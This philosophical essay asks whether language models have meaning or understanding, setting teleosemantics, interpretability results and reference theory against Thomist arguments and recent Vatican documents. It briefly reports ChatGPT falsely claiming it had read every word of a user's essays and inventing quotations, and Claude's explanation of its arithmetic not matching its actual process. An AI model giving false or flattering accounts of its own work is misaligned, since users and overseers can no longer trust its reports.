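In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, but so do certain metal slugs, and nothing in the device's wiring makes the slugs errors and the quarters successes. Q means "this is a quarter" only because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

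Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and an ordinary vending machine responds to both coins in the same way. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it goes into the same state for the same coins as before. But in Panama that state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter is now a kind of slug.

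Dennett adds that nobody has to decide on the new meaning. If the machine reaches Panama by accident, the state it enters on accepting its first balboa means nothing. People nearby may then get into the habit of relying on the machine, and that state will come to mean "balboa" without anyone intending it and without an exact moment when the meaning changed.

A Thomist can accept nearly all of this, since it is close to what Ross says about calculators. But Dennett treats animals the same way. A frog's eye responds to small dark spots moving across the retina, and the frog flicks out its tongue. In the wild the spots are nearly always flies. Dennett imagines a zoo with no flies, where the keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. The frogs best at catching pellets leave the most offspring, and after enough generations the state that used to mean "fly" means "pellet".

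Dennett then turns to people, using a story he does not vouch for, in which the Siamese had a word for cats but had only ever seen Siamese cats. He thinks that when they first saw another breed, there may have been no fact about whether their word already applied to it until they had a reason to settle the question. He concludes that human meanings are "just as derived" as those of the vending machine and the frog. All of them depend on function, and where function does not determine a meaning, there is nothing more to find out.

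Dennett was surprised that philosophers dismissed this idea so quickly. In *Postscript, 1994*, he points out that biologists do not dispute its starting point, that human bodies are products of a design process that primarily tracks the "interests" of genes. That is true, but the philosophers who objected mostly doubted that the biology explains meaning.

Dennett's conclusion does less damage to the Thomist argument than it seems to, because "derived" can mean two things. In the sense that matters for that argument, derived meaning is borrowed from a mind. Natural selection is not a mind, so if it gave human thoughts their meaning, that meaning is original. If "derived" means only that the meaning comes from something outside the thinker, Aquinas would agree that human meaning is derived, since he holds that people get their concepts from the things they perceive. Dennett and the Thomists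 actually disagree about whether a process without a mind can produce meaning.

A Thomist can accept that a frog's state is about flies, because frogs have senses but no intellect and the argument from concepts does not rule this out. The dispute is over Dennett's step from the frog to the human being. The story about cats makes the step look easy because it is quite plausible that an everyday word has no settled meaning for cases nobody has met, but this is much less plausible for "plus". Dennett would have to say that where the function of a person's adding does not decide between addition and some rival, there is no fact about which of them the person means, and so reject Ross's premise that formal thinking is determinate.

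### Millikan on what selection selects for

Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, thinks that selection can give thoughts a fairly exact content. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or of helping the system respond to. It has that function because systems of its kind evolved to use such states to guide successful behaviour. Similarly, animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise it makes is not.

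This theory offers a standard for malfunction that does not come from a designer, which Kripke could not find in the physics of a calculator. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, gives the example of the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram is useful mainly when the dryer breaks, because it describes how the dryer is supposed to work, not how it is working now. Engineers set the standard for the dryer, but a heart's standard comes from its history of selection, and a heart that stops pumping has failed whether or not anyone judges that it has.

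Dennett thinks that finding out what nature designed something for is a kind of interpretation, which always leaves the interpreter some freedom. Millikan objects that poor evidence about what selection favoured does not make the past itself indefinite. (Feser made the same distinction between evidence and fact when he replied to Dillard.) She accepts some indefiniteness, but thinks it does not spread to everything a creature thinks. A peacock's tail, for instance, is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. In the same way, a sense organ might be under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, and its message would then be ambiguous between them.

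On Millikan's view, the frog's state does not represent a dark spot on the retina, because no such spot ever fed a frog. But we could say that the flick of the tongue helped because it caught a fly, or food, or certain proteins. Millikan thinks there is probably no principled way to decide how abstractly to describe the content, and she calls this vagueness.

Millikan has an answer to Buechner's point that selection would have favoured quadding just as much as adding. The clause in quus about giving 5 for large numbers never helped anyone, so by the reasoning that rules out the dark spot, it is not part of what selection favoured. She also holds that selection preserves mechanisms that work on definite principles, not just a list of successful responses.

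But the same reasoning counts against addition. Giving the right sum for numbers too long for anyone to read never helped anyone either. People benefited from getting the right sums for the numbers they actually met, and addition and quaddition give the same sums for those. Selection therefore supports neither quaddition's odd clause nor addition's infinitely many further cases. It leaves the content vague exactly where Ross says that adding is exact. I think this is the best Thomist reply to Millikan.

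A defender of Millikan could reply that people learn addition rather than inherit it, and that selection gave them the capacity to pick up the general rule behind a set of examples. Someone who has learned to add would then have a state whose function is to follow the rule without limit. This answer is promising, but it assumes that addition is the one rule behind the examples. To justify that, the defender needs something like Lewis's idea that some mathematical functions are more natural than others.

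Thomists can also use two objections that other philosophers have raised. Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by accident. Swampman talks just as the person does but has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory his words mean nothing. Many people find that hard to believe. Millikan answers that no such being exists, and that intentional systems are "as essentially designed as magnets are aligned". Either way, the objection does not count against a language model, which does have a history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Teleosemantics can explain why a frog's state means one thing and not another, given that the frog already uses its states to guide what it does. But as an account of how anything came to represent in the first place, the theory assumes the kind of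 organization it is supposed to explain.

### Whether training gives a network functions

Language models did not evolve, so on the strictest reading of the theory their states have no functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training can take the place of evolution. Training reduces a network's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts, and the paper holds that a set of numbers gets its function from how it helps reduce the loss.

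Training changes a single network step by step, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce. But a child who learns to read also changes step by step, and Millikan allows that learning can determine what a state represents. In both cases the state is there because of what earlier versions of it did, which seems to be what matters for having a function.

It is harder to say what training selects *for*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that in pre-training only the probability of words affects how the network is adjusted. Suppose the training text often repeats the myth that a duck's quack has no echo. A network that predicts this sentence does well, even though the sentence is false. So pre-training appears to give a network the function of predicting words, not of representing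 ducks.

This conclusion is too quick. As Millikan remarks, natural selection is sensitive only to whether an organism reaches the next generation. Yet on her theory the frog's state represents flies, not the next generation, because responding to flies is how the state helped frogs leave offspring. Similarly, part of a network could have the function of tracking something other than words, if tracking it is how that part helps to predict words.

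Fine-tuning brings in meaning more directly. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuning tends to select against false or incoherent answers *because* they are false or incoherent. A good Thomist reply is that when people judge the answers, the standard comes from their intellects, so any resulting meaning seems to be borrowed from them.

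But a learner's understanding can be their own even when someone else supplies the standard. A teacher who corrects a child's sums supplies the standard, and the child still comes to understand addition for herself. The Thomist will say that the child has an intellect to train and the network does not. That may be true, but then the relevant difference is the intellect rather than the origin of the standard.

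### What a network's internal states stand for

Experiments can test whether any part of a network keeps track of something other than words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions models that represent the state of a game board. In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no picture of the board and no rules. They could work out from the network's internal numbers which squares were empty and which player's pieces were on the others. When they altered those numbers to fit a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position.

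The second result matters more for teleosemantics than the first. The network's internal numbers could match the board without affecting its predictions, just as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping without helping to move blood. But changing the numbers changed the predictions in the right way, so it is reasonable to say that the network uses them to keep track of the board, and that training preserved them for that reason.

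In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit, using a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

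These findings help to apply Klima's distinction between codes that people set at will and codes that natural causes determine. Klima notes in the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics volume that natural codes are more limited, because not just anything can cause anything else.

A language model contains both kinds of code. The number that stands for the token "egg" is arbitrary, and developers could shuffle all such numbers before training and get an equally good model. But nobody assigned a role to the component that responds to a 6 and a 9. The researchers had to discover its role by experiment, and they could have been wrong about it. They could not change that role by agreement, just as a photographer cannot make dark patches on a heat-sensitive film stand for cold by deciding that they should. By Klima's own test, the component belongs to a natural code.

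Claude's explanation of how it got 95, that it carried the one, does not match the process that produced the answer. The explanation very probably came from what people have written about arithmetic, and in that sense the model borrowed it, but the model did not borrow the process. So even if every word a model produces has derived meaning, it does not follow that everything inside the model does.

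A Thomist can reply that the natural causes in this case were texts. A network's states would then naturally encode patterns in what people write, and people's minds have already put the meaning there. This reply is strong for a word like "egg", where the model is connected to eggs only through writers who had seen some. It is weaker for Othello, because the lists of moves contained no description of the board, and weaker still for a network that learns from photographs. Information can also pass through intermediate steps and still be about its source, as when the heat of Klima's soup carries information about the burner even though the pot is in between.

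The better Thomist reply is that none of this amounts to *universal* meaning. Klima never denied that a film can carry information, but he denies that anything material can have a general concept except by convention. On this view, a component that responds to a 6 and a 9 would be a sorting device, like Adler's machines that distinguished triangles from squares.

This reply is consistent, but Klima needs a reason for it, and his was that every physical record keeps information about place and time. The component in Claude seems to be another counterexample. It responds in the same way to 36 + 59 and to 16 + 29, and nothing in its response records which sum it was. The component may well fall short of a concept of addition, but if it does, the reason can't be that it retains what is particular.

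*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws a different distinction, between functional and human-like understanding. It accepts that models have functional understanding, because they have rich internal representations and can abstract and apply what they have learned in new areas. It says they lack human-like understanding, which is embodied and involves experience. Thomists should hesitate to adopt this distinction, because they assign experience to the body and think that a dog has it. If abstraction is the mark of the intellect, then functional understanding sounds more like intellect than the human-like understanding that the paper says models lack.

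### Words that refer through a chain of use

So far the question has been about states inside a network, but its words may have meaning for a different reason. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a model's words are connected to things in the world. They compare two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message.

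The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because his message credits Giuseppe Peano with a proof that was Kurt Gödel's. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. Then everything of substance that he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His message is still about Peano, which is why it is false, so his beliefs cannot be what connects the name to Peano.

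Kripke and Putnam explained such cases by the causal theory of reference, on which a word keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, however little later speakers know. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and many other people cannot either. But if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because it has done so in their community, and because they are willing to defer to people who know about trees.

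Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the argument that a model trained only on text has access only to the form of words. They reply that each word in the text has a history that connects it with something, whether or not the model has any access to that history, so the text is more than form. This does not quite contradict Bender and Koller, who argued that a model could not *learn* the connection from text, because Luke could refer to Peano without having learned who he was.

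The answer then depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. One reason to doubt that a model belongs is that speakers may need to intend each word to refer to whatever other people use it to refer to. This intention cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. But ants have no such intention, and it is hard to say whether a language model does.

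They end with an imaginary case. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is through a screen on which he can read and send text. He gradually learns to use it competently, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things he has never seen or touched. The comparison with a language model is fair as far as isolation goes, but Izzy is human, and a Thomist will say that this is why we so readily accept that he means what he writes.

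Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that an account of meaning can leave out intentions. They hold that social conventions and fairly mechanical processes already explain much of how human language works, and that the same explanation covers a chatbot's sentences. They call meaning "a low bar". In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. These statements could be false only if they meant something. Stone and Stojnić add that we can attribute meaning to a chatbot's sentences without endorsing what they say.

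Thomists have little reason to resist any of this. A chain of use is a way of borrowing meaning, which fits the view that a model's words belong to a language that people share. Thomists also have a good argument about how the chain starts. Someone who points at a tree and says "Let's call this an elm" has to mean the kind of tree, and not this one tree, or its leaves, or trees in general. Pointing alone does not settle that. If settling it takes a general concept, the chain begins with an intellect, and causal theories of reference explain only how far the meaning can then be passed on.

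A materialist can answer that a brain could pick out the kind, so the argument does not establish that the first speaker's concept was immaterial. But it does show that causal theories do not support the claim that a model's words have *original* meaning. These theories do undermine the claim that a machine's words are second-rate because their meaning is borrowed, since by this standard Luke's word "Peano" and most of the names anyone uses are borrowed too.

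Referring to something is also not the same as understanding it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him. Someone can refer to beeches without being able to recognize one, and the names in a parish register refer to hundreds of people although the register understands nothing. The easier it is for a word to refer, the less we can infer from its reference about whoever or whatever produced it. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish what a model's words refer to from what the model refers to, and make no claim about the second.

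### Cappelen and Dever's case for machine minds

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which understands questions and has beliefs, goals and knowledge. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of how a network works. They then add assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another, so that anything that understands and answers questions must have many other mental abilities too. They leave consciousness aside.

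Cappelen and Dever devote much of their argument to bad reasons for disagreeing. One is what they call the "just an X" fallacy, such as saying that a language model is just autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it does not follow that it is *just* linen and cotton and has no value. The critic might add that predicting text fully explains everything the model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it excludes understanding them, the critic has assumed the conclusion.

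A model's mistakes are also a bad reason to conclude that it has no mind, though Feser uses errors about the word "love" this way. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes from this that they have no thoughts.

Neither point counts against Feser's main argument. He gets from "a model is a material process" to "a model is just a material process" by adding the premise that no material process can grasp a concept, so his reasoning is valid even if that premise is false. He can also say that we only seem to observe ChatGPT understanding, as an audience only seems to see magic.

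Cappelen and Dever are right, however, that an observation should stand until someone gives a good reason to set it aside. Feser's reason is the premise about material processes, so his objection is only as strong as his case for that premise.

Cappelen and Dever call the rest of the debate a series of "Games of Lacks". In each game, a critic names something that models supposedly lack, such as a body or contact with the world, and Cappelen and Dever answer either that models have it or that a mind does not need it. One game concerns original meaning. Dennett's view would support the answer that a mind does not need original meaning, since he holds that nobody has it. The evidence about networks' internal states would support the answer that models already have some. A defender of machine understanding cannot give both answers, because if no meaning is original, the meaning of a network's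 states is not original either. It is better to defend the answer that models have some original meaning, since this does not require denying that people determinately mean addition by "plus".

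## What the Catholic Church's documents say about machine understanding

The Catholic Church has taken an official position on machine understanding twice since the start of 2025. The Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May 2026. The Church's conclusion is close to that of Klima, Ross and Feser, but it reaches that conclusion mostly for other reasons. The three philosophers write in their own names, and no Catholic has to agree with them.

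### Functional and human intelligence

The note comes from two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. They quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a research field. McCarthy described artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The departments call this view of intelligence functional, because it considers only what a system does. They contrast it with human intelligence, which they describe as a power of the whole person.

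The Vatican uses the Turing test as its example of the functional view. Like Feser, it objects that the test ignores how a machine produces its answers. It also objects that the test covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out much of human experience, including abstraction, emotions, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility.

The complaint about range is weaker than Feser's objection, because someone could answer it by devising a broader test. A footnote rules out that answer, stating that even if a future artificial general intelligence appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". This claim is as strong as any of Feser's, but the footnote gives no argument for it. A Thomist would support it by arguing that no material process can grasp a concept.

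The note's best-known sentence says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". A footnote adds that if people speak of machines thinking, they should mean "calculative" thinking and not critical thinking, because human thought is a creative process that eludes programming.

That reason suits the rule-based programs of McCarthy's time better than a neural network. Nobody programmed the steps Claude took to find its operator with no invariant subspace. The Vatican itself accepts that AI can suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee. So if a machine's creativity falls short of a person's, it must be for some reason other than a programmer having dictated the result.

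### What the note takes from Aquinas

The Vatican bases its account of human intelligence largely on Aquinas. It distinguishes *intellectus*, the immediate grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. For example, a person sees at once that a whole is greater than its part, but has to work out that there is no largest prime number. Aquinas regarded these as two operations of the same power.

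A footnote compares this distinction with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast and slow thinking. The comparison is loose, since Kahneman's fast thinking includes snap judgments that are often wrong, whereas *intellectus* is a grasp of truth. It also doesn't support the claim that the intellect is immaterial, because a materialist can accept everything Kahneman says.

Some of the philosophers' premises appear in the note. The Vatican says, citing Aquinas, that people can grasp the natures of things by abstraction, but it uses this to distinguish people from animals, not from computers. It also says that human intelligence can "access the totality of being", which resembles the premise of the argument from range. The Vatican says that people transcend the material world through the soul, but does not offer the argument from range as proof of this.

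The Vatican comes closest to Searle and Feser in a passage on meaning. It counts semantic understanding among the distinctly human capacities and explains in a footnote that this capacity lets people understand a message in a way that goes beyond its material structure, "such as computer code". For instance, someone who receives a warning in Morse code understands that a ship is sinking and doesn't just register dots and dashes. The footnote adds that the capacity needs a "personal subjectivity", meaning someone who understands, to be fully realized. It does not mention the universality of concepts.

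A later passage about idolatry also contains something like the idea of borrowed meaning. The Vatican says that AI can "speak", or at least seems to, and calls it a pale reflection of humanity because human minds designed it and it learned from what people had made. The Vatican is warning against worshipping machines here and does not offer a theory of how signs get their meaning.

Ross's argument from determinate meaning does not appear in the Vatican note's 117 paragraphs or its footnotes, and the note cites neither Ross nor Kripke.

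### Understanding without a body

The Vatican argues mainly from the fact that people have bodies, grow up and live with others. It says human intelligence develops through sensation, emotion, social life and "lived experiences in the flesh". An AI system has no body and learns by calculation from large datasets, including records of human experience. The Vatican says people can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match these experiences.

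Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, reads the note in much the same way. He writes in Commonweal that its case rests on a broad definition of intelligence, which includes loving and choosing, and on the embodied and relational character of human intelligence.

The Vatican objects partly because a machine lacks a living body, whereas Ross thinks a machine cannot add because it is *only* physical. The two views are compatible, and Aquinas held something like both. The Vatican cites him for the point that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body.

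But lacking a body does not by itself show that something understands nothing. Aquinas believed that angels understand without bodies, and Catholics believe the same of God. The Vatican's statements about the body therefore describe how *human beings* understand. They support the conclusion that a language model does not understand as people do, which is much weaker than the conclusion that it cannot think.

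The examples of illness and sunsets also fail to show that all understanding depends on having had the experience. A doctor who has never had gout does not know what an attack feels like, but may understand the disease far better than the patient does. Experience does add something that a textbook cannot supply, and a model trained on text presumably lacks it.

If the body matters because it brings a person into contact with things, robots also weaken the argument. A robot with cameras and touch sensors does not work only from records of other people's experiences. The Vatican could reply that sensors are not flesh and that a robot feels nothing, but then the argument would be about consciousness.

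### Whether the limits are permanent

The Vatican introduces its section on the limits of AI by contrasting human intelligence with "current AI systems", and later says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. These words suggest that later systems might do better. But the Vatican adds no such qualification when it says that AI cannot think, that AI remains inside a "logical-mathematical framework" with inherent limits, and that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy.

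The Vatican probably considers the difference permanent, despite the word "currently". Elsewhere in the note it says, without mentioning time, that only a human being is truly a moral agent and that AI can only simulate relationships. The footnote about future general intelligence also supports this reading. The Vatican may have qualified the other sentences only out of caution about a technology that was changing quickly.

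Banchoff is more willing to leave the question open. In Commonweal, he says the gulf between human and machine intelligence may close if someone shows that consciousness and free will have purely material causes, and machines can replicate them. He thinks nobody has shown this, and calls the belief that a computer could become conscious an article of faith. He also doubts whether the note's claim that machines cannot replicate real empathy will remain true.

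A Thomist could not accept Banchoff's condition as he states it. The argument from concepts implies that consciousness is not enough for understanding, and if the argument is sound, no future discovery could show that the intellect has purely material causes. Banchoff's defence of the note is easier to believe than the Thomist one because it rests only on the claim that the evidence so far favours a difference. For the same reason, it cannot establish the Vatican footnote's claim about every future system.

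### The Vatican research group

For a longer account of the human person, the Vatican refers readers to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (Gaudet, Herzfeld et al., 2024), which one of the same departments sponsored. The book brings together the work of twenty theologians, philosophers and ethicists from North America. Paul Tighe, who later signed *Antiqua et Nova* as one of the officials responsible for it, wrote the foreword.

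Gaudet and colleagues title their chapter on consciousness "Consciousness: A Sine Qua Non of Relationality and Intelligence", meaning that nothing can be intelligent, or have real relationships, without being conscious. If so, showing that a language model is not conscious is enough to show that it is not intelligent, without a theory of universal concepts. Like Menuge's argument, this one then depends on a claim about machine consciousness.

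Tighe praises the group for its commitment to finding consensus, but also likens the book to an *instrumentum laboris*, the working paper that bishops discuss at a synod. The group's members do not all agree about machines. Wales, one of the four editors, holds that a computer's states have meaning only in relation to human purposes. Cutter, another contributor, has since argued that if engineers build machines with general intelligence, some of them may well have souls. A machine with a soul would presumably have thoughts of its own, so Cutter's view is hard to reconcile with the footnote in *Antiqua et Nova* about future systems. Both men nevertheless belonged to a group that the Vatican had invited to study the question.

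### Leo XIV's encyclical

Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026. The Pillar's reader's guide, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the social problems of the industrial revolution. Leo XIV had chosen his name partly because he thought AI was causing another industrial revolution.

In paragraph 99 Leo writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack an emotional, relational and spiritual perspective. This statement applies more directly to language models than the one in *Antiqua et Nova*, since it concerns whether a system understands its own words. Leo does not argue from determinate meaning here either.

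Leo's explanation is quite convincing for some subjects. A chatbot can write a good letter of condolence, but if it has never loved or lost anyone, in a clear sense it doesn't understand what the letter is about. The explanation is much less convincing for arithmetic, because it is hard to see what feeling or relationship a person needs to understand that 7 is a prime number. Ross's argument, by contrast, works best for arithmetic and logic.

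Aquinas would also not treat feeling as a mark of the intellect, since he held that animals feel too. The word "spiritual" comes closer to his view. If a spiritual perspective is one that belongs to an immaterial soul, Leo is saying that machines do not understand because they have no such soul. Thomists draw the same conclusion, but proving it still requires an argument that understanding depends on such a soul.

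### Whether a Catholic has to accept the philosophers' proofs

An encyclical, the pope's own formal letter, has more authority than a note. Encyclicals were historically addressed to bishops but, as the Daily Caller News Foundation explains, are now also addressed to Catholics in general and the public. Four Vatican officials signed the note *Antiqua et Nova*, and according to its last lines, Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. Under a 1990 instruction, *Donum Veritatis*, documents of the Vatican's doctrinal office share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority when he has expressly approved them.

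Neither document defines a dogma, but Catholics are not free to ignore them. The Second Vatican Council taught that Catholics owe a pope's ordinary teaching "religious submission" of mind and will. To judge how firmly he intends a claim, they should consider the kind of document, how often he repeats the claim and how he words it. A statement about what AI systems can do is partly about technology, on which the Church claims no special expertise.

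A Catholic can accept the conclusion and reject Ross's or Klima's proof, because the Church has adopted neither argument. Catholic theologians commonly hold that even when the Church defines a doctrine, it does not guarantee every argument offered for it. John Paul II wrote in the encyclical *Fides et Ratio* (1998) that the Church has no philosophy of its own and does not canonize any particular one.

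Rejecting *every* possible proof is harder for a Catholic to defend than rejecting a particular one. In 1855 a Vatican congregation required the French writer Augustin Bonnetty, who distrusted philosophical reasoning, to agree that reason can prove with certainty that the soul is spiritual. The ruling came from a Vatican office, not a council, but it gives a Catholic a reason to be more cautious than Buridan, who held on faith alone that the intellect is immaterial. A Catholic who finds fault with both Ross's and Klima's arguments can still think a better proof exists.

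The Church's teaching about the human soul also doesn't settle whether a machine could understand. The Catechism teaches that God directly creates each person's spiritual soul. Someone can believe this, and believe that people understand by means of that soul, without being certain that this is the only way to understand. Ross and Klima try to rule out machine understanding by arguing that nothing material can understand. A Catholic who instead relies on what *Antiqua et Nova* says about bodies and relationships has good reason to doubt that today's chatbots understand grief or friendship. That reason would weaken if engineers built a machine that had sensations and grew up among people, but Ross's argument, if sound, would still apply.
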